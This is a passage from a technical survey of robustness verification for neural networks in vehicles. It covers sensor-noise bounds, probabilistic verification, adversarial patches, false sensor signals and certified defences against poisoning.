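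The asymmetric variant measures increases and decreases separately. The braking car has a threshold of 27.5 m. At a true distance of 26 m, it still brakes if the reading is too short by any amount, but it does not brake if the reading is too long by more than 1.5 m. The symmetric measure would give 1.5 m, which would not show that only long readings are dangerous. Grese and Pasareanu note that the asymmetric test can also expose biases in a network.

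Per-feature sensitivity can rank sensors, but it does not prove the bounded property, because real errors occur in several inputs at once. For example, a network might change its decision when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. At (0, 0), either input alone can increase by up to 1 without changing the decision, but increasing both by 0.6 changes it.

The measure also applies to only one input point at a time. To cover larger regions, Grese and Pasareanu describe a method that groups training data with the same label into clusters and proves that the label stays the same within some radius r of a cluster's centre. If the true value lies within r − δ of the centre and the sensor error is at most δ, the reading lies within r, so the label is still correct for that cluster.

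For a network with a numerical output, the usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in X

The Lipschitz constant L limits how much a sensor error can change the output. For example, a controller might take distance and speed, scaled so that 100 m and 40 m/s each become 1, and output a braking rate in m/s². A distance error of 0.5 m and a speed error of 0.2 m/s both become 0.005, so the combined error has size 0.005 in the ℓ∞ norm. If L is 60 for that norm, the braking rate changes by at most 60 × 0.005 = 0.3 m/s².

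The calculation can also start from the allowed variation in braking rate and find a sufficient sensor accuracy. If the braking rate may vary by only 0.1 m/s², a scaled error of 0.1/60 ≈ 0.0017 is small enough. This corresponds to a distance sensor accurate to 0.17 m and a speed sensor accurate to 0.07 m/s.

Computing L exactly is hard, and a simple upper bound can be far too high. The network f(x) = max(0, 3x) − max(0, 2x) has slope 0 for negative x and slope 1 for positive x, so L = 1. A common shortcut multiplies the largest amplification of each layer, here 3 for the first layer and 2 for the second, which gives 6. For a sensor error of 0.1, the shortcut gives a bound of 0.6 on the output change, while the true maximum is 0.1.

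Even the exact Lipschitz constant describes only the steepest part of the function. The car's threshold rule has no Lipschitz constant, because the command jumps from no braking to full braking at one reading, but the car is provably safe with a suitable threshold.

### Probabilistic robustness

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, combine the Lipschitz inequality with a probability. They argue that local robustness is too strong for a system without an adversary, since a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable. They also consider it too weak, because it covers only the neighbourhoods of inputs that someone happened to choose. Their alternative, with η for the permitted failure probability, is

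Pr(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k · ‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − η

Here x and x′ are both drawn from the distribution of real inputs. When two real inputs are close together, the distance between their outputs must usually be at most k times the distance between the inputs. For a classifier, the outputs are the probabilities it assigns to the labels.

This formula differs slightly from the noise property because x′ is another situation that the world might produce, while a noisy reading x + n may not resemble any real situation. The formula also omits Y(x), so a network could satisfy it and still be consistently wrong.

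To check the property, Mangal and colleagues propose an algorithm with four steps:

1. Place two copies of the network side by side, so that a single input to the combined network is a pair (x, x′).
2. Work backward from the outputs that violate the inequality to a set of flat-sided regions that contains every violating pair, and possibly some harmless ones.
3. Sample pairs from each region, discard those more than δ apart, and estimate the probability of a violation there.
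4. Add up the estimates and accept the network if the total is at most η.

The paper contains no experiments. Step 3 relies on sampling, so the final answer is a statistical estimate, and an unlucky set of samples could lead the algorithm to accept a network that fails too often.

Mangal and colleagues expect that the distribution of real inputs will usually be unknown, and they suggest using a standard distribution in that case. The resulting probability applies to the assumed distribution and could be very different in actual use.

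### How many samples are enough

The simplest estimate of a failure probability comes from running the network on N random noisy inputs and counting the failures. Often there are none. If the true failure probability is p, then N independent samples all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. To conclude with confidence c that the failure probability is below p, this number must be at most 1 − c, which gives

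N ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For small p and 95 percent confidence, N is about 3/p. The table lists the number of failure-free samples for several cases.

| Failure probability to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 917 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,206 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 9.2 million |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra samples, but estimating the probability of rarer failures takes many more. Importance sampling, which Mangal and colleagues use in step 3, reduces the number needed by drawing most samples from the region where failures occur and then correcting the estimate for this uneven sampling.

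With a threshold of 28 m and the same Gaussian error, the braking car misses its last chance to brake only if a reading is too long by at least 1 m, or five standard deviations. The probability of this is about 2.9 in ten million, so ordinary sampling would need about 3.5 million readings on average to produce one such error. Importance sampling draws errors from a bell curve centred on 1 m, so about half the samples are failures. It weights each failure by the ratio of its true probability density to the density used for the draw, which here is at most about 4 in a million. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the true probability. With 1,000 samples, its standard error is about 8 percent of the result. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 600 million samples for the same precision.

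The shortcut requires knowing where the failures are. If a network also failed on readings that are much too short, samples centred on 1 m would almost never reveal it. The backward analysis in step 2 addresses this because the regions it computes contain every possible violation.

### Proving bounds on the probability

Some verifiers prove a lower and an upper bound on the probability of an acceptable output, so their results don't depend on luck. The method in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* divides the input space into boxes and runs an ordinary verifier on each one. A box is safe if every input in it gives an acceptable output, and unsafe if none does. A simple formula gives the probability of each box under the Gaussian distribution. The total probability of the safe boxes is the lower bound, and one minus the total for the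 unsafe boxes is the upper bound. The method keeps splitting the undecided boxes, starting with the most probable.

On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability of meeting the requirement ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points. For one network, this probability lies between 92.3 and 97.2 percent, so the probability of a violation is at least 2.8 percent. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap was between 8 and 65 percentage points. Such intervals can show that a network fails too often, but they are much too wide to show that failures are as rare as one in a million.

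The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) therefore split the problem into cases according to whether a ReLU's input is negative. Within each case that ReLU is linear, which makes the probability easier to bound. They asked whether the output stays acceptable under small Gaussian noise with at least 95 percent probability, and allowed 120 seconds per problem.

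On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, the best version of Wang and Tsiotras's verifier settled 48 percent of the problems, while an earlier verifier that splits the inputs settled 92 percent. On a set of handwritten-digit problems with 784 inputs, their verifier settled 100 percent and the earlier one 19 percent. To save time, Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probabilities within each case by sampling, so their results hold with a statistical confidence, which is above 99.99 percent for nearly all problems.

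The 95 percent requirement is weak for a machine that acts on every reading. At ten readings per second, a controller with a 5 percent failure rate would produce a bad output every two seconds on average.

### A parking car with a noisy lidar

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues tested how noise affects a network that parks a simulated car. The network receives 61 distances from a lidar, which measures them with laser pulses, along with some vehicle signals. It uses the last five sets of readings, taken five per second, and outputs throttle, brake, steering and reverse commands. Without added noise, it parked successfully in 96 percent of attempts.

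The researchers described two dangerous commands for each of three situations with obstacles close by. For example, when a vehicle is parked on each side of the space, strong acceleration to the left counts as dangerous. The verifier Marabou confirmed that the network gave none of the six commands when the sensor readings were free of noise.

Bellotti and colleagues then added random noise and ran each test 1,000 times. With Gaussian noise, the network commanded strong acceleration to the left in 11 percent of runs, with a sampling uncertainty of about two percentage points either way. They also tried pixel noise, which replaces some readings with arbitrary values, to simulate raindrops or a broken sensor element. Pixel noise generally did less harm.

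In almost all the tests, dangerous commands became more common as the noise increased and then less common, because the car more often stayed where it was. Bellotti and colleagues suggest that a stationary car could safely ask the driver to take over. But they did not train the network to stop when its readings were poor, and strong Gaussian noise pushes the readings outside the range of its training data, so it might not stop in other situations. Because dangerous commands usually peaked at an intermediate noise level, a test at only the highest expected level could miss the most dangerous one.

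The study used a formal verifier, Marabou, but did not prove the bounded property. The noise was random, and Marabou did not check a whole range of possible errors, which Bellotti and colleagues leave to future work. For a test in which all 1,000 runs were safe, the formula for failure-free samples gives a failure probability of at most 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence, for that situation and noise level.

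### Blur, weather and camera movement

Gaussian noise usually means that each pixel or lidar ray has its own independent error. Blur, fog and a tilted camera change many inputs together, in a pattern that depends on only a few numbers. The bounded property can describe such a disturbance directly:

for every κ in B, f(T(x, κ)) lies in Y(x)

T(x, κ) is the image that the camera records when the disturbance has parameters κ, such as the angle of a tilt, and B is the range of those parameters. A box around the original image would have to be very large to contain all the tilted views. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that such a box includes far more than the real views, so the resulting bounds are too loose to prove robustness.

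Their own method covers camera movement in front of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. For such a surface, geometry gives an exact formula for each pixel's value at any camera position. The method samples this value at several positions and fits straight-line bounds above and below the samples. The true curve might cross a bound between samples, so the method uses a Lipschitz constant to calculate how far it could cross and shifts the bound by that amount. This constant limits how fast the pixel's value changes as the camera moves, rather than how fast the network's output changes with the pixel. An ordinary verifier then checks the network for all images within the bounds.

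Durand and colleagues applied the method to a pilot-assistance network that detects whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 16 percent of test images for camera shifts of 10 cm, and 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree. For a handwritten-digit network, the certified share fell from 76 percent at a sideways rotation of 1 degree to 25 percent at 5 degrees and zero at 10. The network does not necessarily fail on an uncertified image, because the pixel bounds still include some impossible images. The runway network also had no special training for robustness.

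The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 verification competition covers much smaller movements. Its networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object while the camera moves by distances such as 0.01 mm or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools settled 99 of the 100 problems, proving 93 and finding counterexamples for 6. However, the 10 cm shift in the runway study is ten thousand times larger than a 0.01 mm movement, and an ordinary vibration could move a camera further than MetaRoom allows. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends such work from recognising objects to the actions of robots that steer by camera.

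To certify robustness to blur, *GSmooth* (2022) uses randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's prediction with its most common prediction over many randomly altered copies of the image. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

Other disturbances have no convenient formula. The competition's distribution-shift benchmark replaces T with a second neural network trained to slant images of handwritten digits, a distortion called shear, and the verifier analyzes both networks as one. Six tools settled all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8. The proofs cover the images that the second network can generate, so they apply to real distortions only if that network imitates those distortions well.

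Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, studied a network that finds 23 points on a parked aircraft, from which a second program calculates the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera. To create disturbances, they pasted people and vehicles into photographs and considered every blend of the original image with up to four altered ones. Blending a picture of a person on the left with one of the same person on the right produces two faint people, not one person in the middle, so the proofs do not cover a person who walks across the scene.

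Luo and Liu proved at least 97 percent of cases when the added objects did not touch the aircraft and the error limits were loose (10 degrees for orientation and 4 to 20 m for position, depending on direction). With limits ten times tighter, they proved only 5 to 10 percent, although 89 to 91 percent passed a test with 100 random blends. They attribute the gap to the verifier's approximations. Some cases that passed the test could also exceed the limits for other blends, since 100 samples without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above about 3 percent.

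### Errors that last

Errors can also be correlated over time. Suppose the braking car's sensor misses the obstacle in 1 percent of readings. Engineers raise the threshold to 33 m, which gives the car four readings at which it can still brake in time. It then collides only if the sensor misses the obstacle four times in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. But if the misses happen because low sun blinds the sensor for several seconds, all four readings fail together, and the probability is close to one in 100. The error rate is 1 percent in both cases, so a test of single readings could not distinguish between them.

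A probabilistic proof can include this effect if the network receives several successive readings. In a simple model, readings taken s steps apart have a correlation of a^s, so with a = 0.9, readings ten steps apart still have a correlation of about 0.35. The box method of *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* accepts correlated Gaussian inputs because it can rotate its boxes to line up with the distribution. But the parking network has 305 lidar inputs across its five sets of readings, and the method's bounds were already wide for nine inputs.

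Networks that predict movement depend heavily on sequences of past positions. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) describes a recorded traffic scene in which a standard detection and tracking program supplied a person's past positions. Because of the program's errors, the network predicted a path far from the one it predicted from the true positions. This is only one scene, but the errors came from a real perception program rather than a random number generator.

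The bounded form needs no assumption about correlation, because it covers every sequence of errors within the limits, including an error that never changes. The competition has a benchmark of this kind from Collins Aerospace, in which networks estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor measurements. Its robustness problems allow between 2 and 16 inputs to vary by 5 to 40 percent. Ladner and colleagues report that seven tools solved all 62 problems in the benchmark, some of which concern requirements other than robustness.

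The disadvantage of the bounded form is that it also covers error sequences that a real sensor is unlikely to produce, such as one that jumps from one extreme to the other at every reading. This may partly explain why Julian and Kochenderfer could not rule out endless left and right reversals once they allowed position errors of 5 percent. A further condition, |n_(t+1) − n_t| ≤ ρ, would limit how much the error changes between readings and exclude the most erratic sequences. Engineers would then have to measure ρ for the actual sensor as carefully as they measure δ.

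## Resistance to attack

A limit on sensor error describes how a sensor behaves when nobody interferes with it. An attacker can put a printed pattern on a road sign, send a car false positions, or slip altered pictures into its training data. Resistance to attack is a claim about this adversary: whatever the adversary does within stated limits, the system does not fail. For a single decision, no input in A(x), the set that the attacker can produce from x, may lead to an output in G, the set that serves the attacker. For the closed loop, the claim becomes

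for every s_0 in Init, every sequence of actions a_0, a_1, a_2, … that the threat model allows and every time t, s_t is not in Goal

Goal is the set of states the attacker wants to bring about. A single sequence that reaches one of these states refutes the claim, however unlikely it is to arise by chance.

### The adversary as the environment

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, treat attacks as part of the usual verification problem, with the network as the system, the adversary as the environment, and robustness as the property. An attack on an input x succeeds if the attacker finds an admissible input x* that lies within a fixed distance of x and changes the network's output in the way the attacker wants. The admissibility and distance conditions define A(x), and the output condition defines G, so a proof of resistance shows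 that no input meets all three.

The threat model determines these sets. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, and by whether the attack happens during or after training.

An untargeted attacker wants any wrong output, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit. Untargeted attacks are easier to carry out, and a proof that rules them out is stronger because it also rules out targeted attacks.

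An attacker may want to divert a car without crashing it. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who drives ahead of a camera-guided car and displays images that gradually lead it to a different destination. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes. The attacker tries to keep the car driving smoothly and within the traffic rules, so a proof that the car never collides would not rule out this attack.

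Other attackers want to make a system slow or unavailable. If an attack delayed the braking car's decision by 0.1 seconds, the car would travel another 2 m before braking. The 27 m threshold would then be too short, even though every command was correct.

An attacker may control a trained network's inputs, part of its training data, its weights or its source code. Each kind of control allows different attacks and needs a different certificate.

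A white-box attacker knows the whole network. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings, but can train a substitute network and look for an attack that also works on the original. The formula for resistance does not depend on what the attacker knows, because if no input in A(x) achieves the attacker's goal, knowing the weights does not help. But knowledge matters a lot in experiments, because a network that resists an uninformed attacker may fail against an informed one.

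### Small changes to every pixel

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. According to NIST, researchers had demonstrated such inputs for spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks.

A linear classifier shows why tiny changes can matter. Suppose it computes a score m(x) = w · x + b and chooses the first of two labels if the score is positive. If every entry of x may change by up to ε, the score can fall by at most ε‖w‖₁, the radius times the sum of the absolute weights. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries. With an average absolute weight of 0.05, ‖w‖₁ is about 154, and a radius of 0.008 lets the attacker lower the score by 1.2. Each entry contributes only about 0.0004, but the attacker can choose all 3,072 changes so that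 each lowers the score. The formula also provides a certificate, because no attack in the box can change the label if m(x₀) is greater than ε‖w‖₁.

Neural networks have no such simple formula, so a verifier has to prove local robustness instead. Each proof covers only one image and those close to it, but a car's camera keeps recording new images. Proofs about test images therefore only indicate how often the network will be robust on new ones. Proving robustness for the new images themselves would require a verifier on board that checks each image as it arrives.

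### Known attacks and certified accuracy

A network that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. NIST notes that researchers have a history of testing defences against fairly weak attackers, and that stronger attacks later broke those defences. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise three kinds of attack on a car's cameras, and it classified all 4,450 test examples correctly. But the test used the same three kinds of attack as the training, and Sahu and colleagues assumed that the attacker does not know about the detector, so the result does not show whether the detector would catch an attack designed to evade it.

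Certified accuracy does not depend on any particular attack. It is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that the label stays the same throughout the ball. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports it alongside accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. No attack within the ball can change the label of a certified image, so accuracy under attack is never lower than certified accuracy. The share of images on which the network is both correct and robust lies between the two:

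certified accuracy ≤ robust share ≤ accuracy under known attacks ≤ standard accuracy

Ladner and colleagues report standard and certified accuracy for six networks used in a 2026 competition benchmark. The networks classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, such as cars and birds, or TinyImageNet, which has 200. All six went through certified training, which adjusts the weights to reduce a computed upper bound on the network's error over the whole ball. For each network, the verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

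| Images and radius (ℓ∞) | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

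The radii allow only small changes in colour. An image file usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A radius of 2/255 lets each number change by up to 2, so a value of 128 can become anything from 126 to 130. Hardly any viewer would notice this change. At 8/255, each number can change by up to 8, about 3 percent of the full range. This may show as faint grain in smooth areas such as sky, but a person would still give the picture the same label.

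Training for the larger perturbation radius lowers accuracy considerably. The normal network trained for 8/255 correctly classifies 57.2 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, against 83.5 percent for the one trained for 2/255. NIST regards some trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent.

The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the normal one but may be more robust. If all the undecided images were robust, the normal network at 2/255 would reach 72.6 percent and the wide one 74.6 percent. At 8/255, the undecided images could add only 1.3 points, so slow verification does not explain the low figure. For about 20 percent of the images, the normal network labels the original correctly but mislabels some altered version within the radius.

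Better results at 8/255 probably exist. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves this radius out of one of its comparisons because methods based on Lipschitz constants are clearly the state of the art there.

### Patches and other physical objects

An attacker in the street can't adjust every pixel of a car's camera, but can stick something on a sign. NIST describes black and white stickers that fooled a classifier of road signs, and printed glasses frames that misled face recognition. A patch of this kind changes a small part of the image by as much as the attacker likes:

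x′ = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x

Here r is 1 for pixels inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, z is the attacker's picture, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A certificate must cover every position of the patch and every possible z.

Such certificates exist for image classifiers. One defence, PatchCleanser, uses a set of rectangular masks, placed so that at least one of them completely hides the patch wherever it is. The defence works as follows:

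1. Apply each mask to the image in turn and classify the result. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each masked image whose label differs from the majority and apply every mask to it as a second mask. If its label never changes, return that label.
3. If no label passes this test, return the majority label.

An image is certified if the classifier labels its clean version correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, the mask that hides the patch removes the attacker's influence, so that masked image gets the correct label and keeps it under any second mask. A wrong label cannot pass step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. The defence therefore always returns the correct label for a certified image.

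The number of classifications needed depends on the number of masks. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a mask of width M hides a patch of width p only if the patch's centre lies within a strip of width M − p. An image of width L therefore needs at least L/(M − p) masks in each direction. An image 224 pixels wide, with a patch 32 pixels wide (2 percent of the area) and masks 88 pixels wide, needs 4 masks in each direction, or 16 in all. Checking every ordered pair of masks takes 16² = 256 classifications. *CertMask* needs only one round of masking and reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 percent higher than PatchCleanser's.

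The guarantee covers one rectangular patch of known size, but not a second patch or a larger one. The same restriction applies to object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that the computation needed for one certified defence grows exponentially with the number of patches. In its tests, two uncertified defences protected the detector better than the certified ones, though only against the attack used.

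Certificates can also understate how much protection a defence gives. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares the certified share of images with the share on which several defences withstood actual patch attacks. The gap between the two shares was much smaller for the varied photographs of ImageNet than for traffic signs.

Resistance to attacks that use physical objects is hard to certify in general because nobody has a formula for all the images that such objects could produce. An attacker might use a poster, a projected light or an oddly painted trailer.

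### False sensor signals

An attacker may also take over a sensor or its connection. *LOGIC-DIFF* (An, Stankovic and Ma, 2026) considers attackers who freeze a reading, replay an old one or substitute an invented one. A certificate has to cover every sequence of values the attacker could send through the sensor, including values far from the true ones.

No such certificate is possible for the braking car with a single distance sensor. The attacker can freeze the reading while the car is still beyond its braking threshold, so the car never brakes. Raising the threshold does not help, because the attacker can freeze the reading earlier.

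Additional sensors can restore the guarantee. The braking system of Vin and colleagues uses the median of its sensors' distance estimates, so it tolerates one wrong estimate whatever the cause, even if an attacker fully controls that sensor. It fails if the attacker controls two sensors, or controls one while bad weather disturbs another.

Certificates for more complicated systems are less developed. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) mentions earlier defences that use barrier functions against false sensor signals, but these apply to linear systems. The method of An and colleagues repairs suspicious data using formal rules, such as that a value must stay within a certain range. It reduced forecasting errors in tests with many kinds of attack, but these results are not a proof.

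### Tampering with training data

In a poisoning attack, the adversary inserts or changes examples in the training data. In one form, called a backdoor, the adversary trains the network to respond to a trigger, such as a small symbol, but to behave normally until it is shown that trigger.

A certificate against poisoning has to cover training sets as well as inputs. Let f_D be the network that results from training on data D. The property for an input x is

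for every D′ that differs from D in at most k examples, f_D′(x) = f_D(x)

An ordinary verifier cannot check this, because it analyses one finished network, and training a new network for every possible D′ is impractical. Deep partition aggregation avoids this problem. Engineers divide the data into, say, 101 parts, train one network on each part by a fixed procedure, and let the networks vote. If the division does not depend on what the examples contain, changing one example affects only one vote. Suppose the winning label gets 70 votes and the runner-up 31. An attacker who changes 19 examples can at most narrow the result to 51 to 50, so the decision is certified for k = 19. However, each network learns from only about 1 percent of the data, which usually makes it less accurate.

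Proofs about the finished network also give some protection, because they hold even if someone sabotaged the training. A verifier might prove, for example, that a controller never accelerates towards a nearby obstacle. Proofs of local robustness around clean test images are less useful, because an image with the trigger may lie far outside every certified ball. A verifier could check for a particular trigger, but Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a proof against one trigger does not cover another of similar size.

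### The dispute over norm balls

Most certificates against attack cover small norm balls, and critics object that attackers have no reason to stay inside them. A sticker can turn a black pixel white, a change of 255 brightness levels, when the certificate allows 2 or 8. Attackers also have little need to hide their changes if no human watches the camera's images. Dreossi and colleagues add that changes chosen without regard to what a picture shows can be ad hoc and unrealistic. In their alternative, the attacker changes the scene, for example by moving a car, and a program renders the new image. The attack succeeds if the whole system then violates its specification.

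The size of the ball is also hard to justify. Meng and colleagues point out that a very small ball may not reflect a network's real robustness, while a very large one may include pictures changed so much that a different label is reasonable. A radius that is acceptable for a photograph of a lorry might be large enough to erase a distant pedestrian.

One defense of norm balls is that they are a tractable first case. A ball has an exact definition and needs no model of stickers or weather, and verifiers handle boxes well. The same tools can also handle more realistic cases, such as camera movements, once someone has computed bounds on each pixel. A failure inside the ball is also informative because it reveals two nearly identical pictures that the network treats differently.

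This reply is a better reason to do the research than to rely on the certificates. Certifying a network at 8/255 doesn't guarantee that it resists a sticker, and a network that fails at 8/255 might still withstand every sticker of a given size. For a deployed vehicle, the certificate is relevant only if the threat model includes an attacker who can make small changes to the camera's data.

### From the attacked sensor to the vehicle's motion

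A wrong label or a false position does harm only if it changes what the vehicle does. Several studies from 2026 therefore examine how attacks affect driving.

Sahu and colleagues attacked the cameras of two driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the simulator CARLA, without access to the programs themselves. One attack imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. Another imitated the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference causes. A third added ghost objects by changing each colour value by at most 4 or 8 steps. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

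Transfuser scored 100 without an attack, 5.4 with the ghost objects at 8 steps, and 0.13 under continuous blur. Blurring only every eleventh image, about twice a second, still reduced the score to 36. The blur generally did more damage than the ghost objects even though it is easier for a person to notice, which supports the critics of norm balls.

The smaller differences in this study are unreliable because all the runs used a single 1,130 m route. With ghost objects at 4 steps, for example, Transfuser scored 23.4 when the attack affected every image but only 1.1 when it affected every fourth image. Interfuser, which has a safety controller that restricts its commands, was generally affected less. However, it drove so cautiously without an attack that it ran out of time and scored 74, and under some attacks it scored 100.

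Patches can also affect driving. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded driving data to test one physical patch design on planning networks. For one planner, the patch raised the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9 to 22.8 percent. A patch with a random texture caused no systematic harm, so the effect came from the attacker's choice of pattern, not merely from covering part of the scene.

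*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) concerns cars that share what they perceive, which lets an attacker send false positions of other vehicles. In simulation, falsely placing a vehicle in the victim's lane caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads and cut the victim's speed by about half within a second. Falsely placing a stopped vehicle outside the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds before impact.

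These simulations show that attacks can succeed, but they cannot show that a vehicle is safe from other attacks. Rober and colleagues provide a proof for one class of attack. Their system estimates its position from a camera image with a neural network, and the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. At each time step, a filter does the following:

1. It takes the image it has received and considers every original image within ε of it.
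2. A verifier computes bounds on the network's position estimates for all of these images. The filter widens the bounds by the network's known maximum error, so the resulting set contains the true state.
3. The filter checks whether the planned command is safe for every state in the set, even under the worst permitted disturbance, such as a gust of wind.
4. If it is, the vehicle carries out the command. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the command with the best worst-case outcome.

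The braking car therefore brakes as soon as the shortest distance compatible with the reading is 27 m or less. For other systems, a state is "safe" if the vehicle can stay out of danger forever from there, and a separate calculation identifies these states in advance. Rober and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, a vehicle that starts in a safe state always remains in one.

A simulation tested the filter on an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s that had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line. With ε = 0.021, an attacker who knew the network steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the aircraft stayed on it when the filter was used. The calculation took about 0.03 seconds per step, fast enough for a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds.

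The camera image had only 8 by 16 pixels, and the proof covers systems with a single control input, here the steering angle. The advance calculation also grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the vehicle's state. The first assumption is that near the edge of the safe region, steering in one particular direction helps from every state the vehicle might be in. Engineers can check this before deployment. The second is that the attack leaves the set of possible states small enough, which the vehicle has to check while moving. If that check fails, the theorem no longer guarantees the vehicle's safety.

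## Why noise tolerance and attack resistance are different properties

Rober and colleagues' filter protects the taxiing aircraft from an attacker who changes every camera pixel by up to ε. The proof doesn't depend on the attacker's intentions, so it also holds for a faulty camera that makes changes of the same size. This is why researchers often write noise tolerance and attack resistance with the same formula. But a classifier that gets only one noisy reading in several million wrong can still fail every time against an attacker who makes much smaller changes.

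### When one proof covers both

Bounded noise tolerance requires the output to stay in Y(x) for every error n with ‖n‖ ≤ δ. Suppose an attacker can produce exactly the inputs within δ of x, measured by the same norm, and benefits from every output outside Y(x). The attacker's possible inputs are then exactly the inputs x + n that the permitted errors produce, so the two properties are the same condition and a verifier can establish both with one proof.

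For example, the 27.5 m threshold that protects the braking car from sensor errors of up to 0.5 m also protects it from an attacker who can shift each reading by up to 0.5 m.

Noise tolerance and attack resistance differ when the noise has a probability distribution, because an engineer may then accept errors that are harmful but very rare, while an attacker would choose those errors. They also differ when the threat model gives the attacker powers that the noise bound does not cover, such as freezing a sensor, sticking a patch on a sign or tampering with the training data.

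### A classifier with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1. It chooses the first of two labels when its score is positive, and its score for the current input is 50.

Suppose each input has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variances add up to 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, so the score has a standard deviation of 10. The label changes only if the noise lowers the score by 50, or five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 2.9 in ten million. At ten readings per second, the classifier would make one such mistake in about four days of continuous operation.

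As the previous section showed, an attacker who changes every input by ε can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is 10,000ε here. An ε just over 0.005, a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation, is therefore always enough to change the label.

The two properties differ because random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker's changes all push the score in the same direction. With N inputs, noise of size σ on each input moves the score by about σ√N, and an attack of size ε on each input moves it by εN.

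Bounding the noise does not remove the problem. If an engineer knows only that no error exceeds 0.1, the bounded property fails because the box of radius 0.1 contains the attacker's input. But such inputs fill so little of the box that, if the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the probability of a wrong label is about 2 in a billion billion. In practice, random testing would never find the failure, although an attacker could find it from the weights alone.

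This tiny probability depends on the errors being independent. Suppose all the weights are +1 and the sensors drift together as the temperature changes. A shared drift of just over 0.005 in the wrong direction then changes the label exactly as the attack does, but without an attacker.

### The square root of the dimension

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a general version of this gap. Let r be the ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label, and let d be the input's dimension. For a linear classifier, a change in a random direction typically needs a length of about √d × r, up to a constant factor, to change the label. In the example, the attacker's change has length 0.005 × √10,000 = 0.5, so a random change would need a length of around 50.

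Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker restricted to a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions, who needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as r. Similarly, an attacker who controls only 100 of the 10,000 inputs must change each of them by just over 0.5. The whole change is then about 5 long, which is √(10,000/100) = 10 times the original 0.5. In one demonstration, the researchers allowed only changes that combined the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", scattered over a picture. The words were too faint to see, but the network still gave the wrong label.

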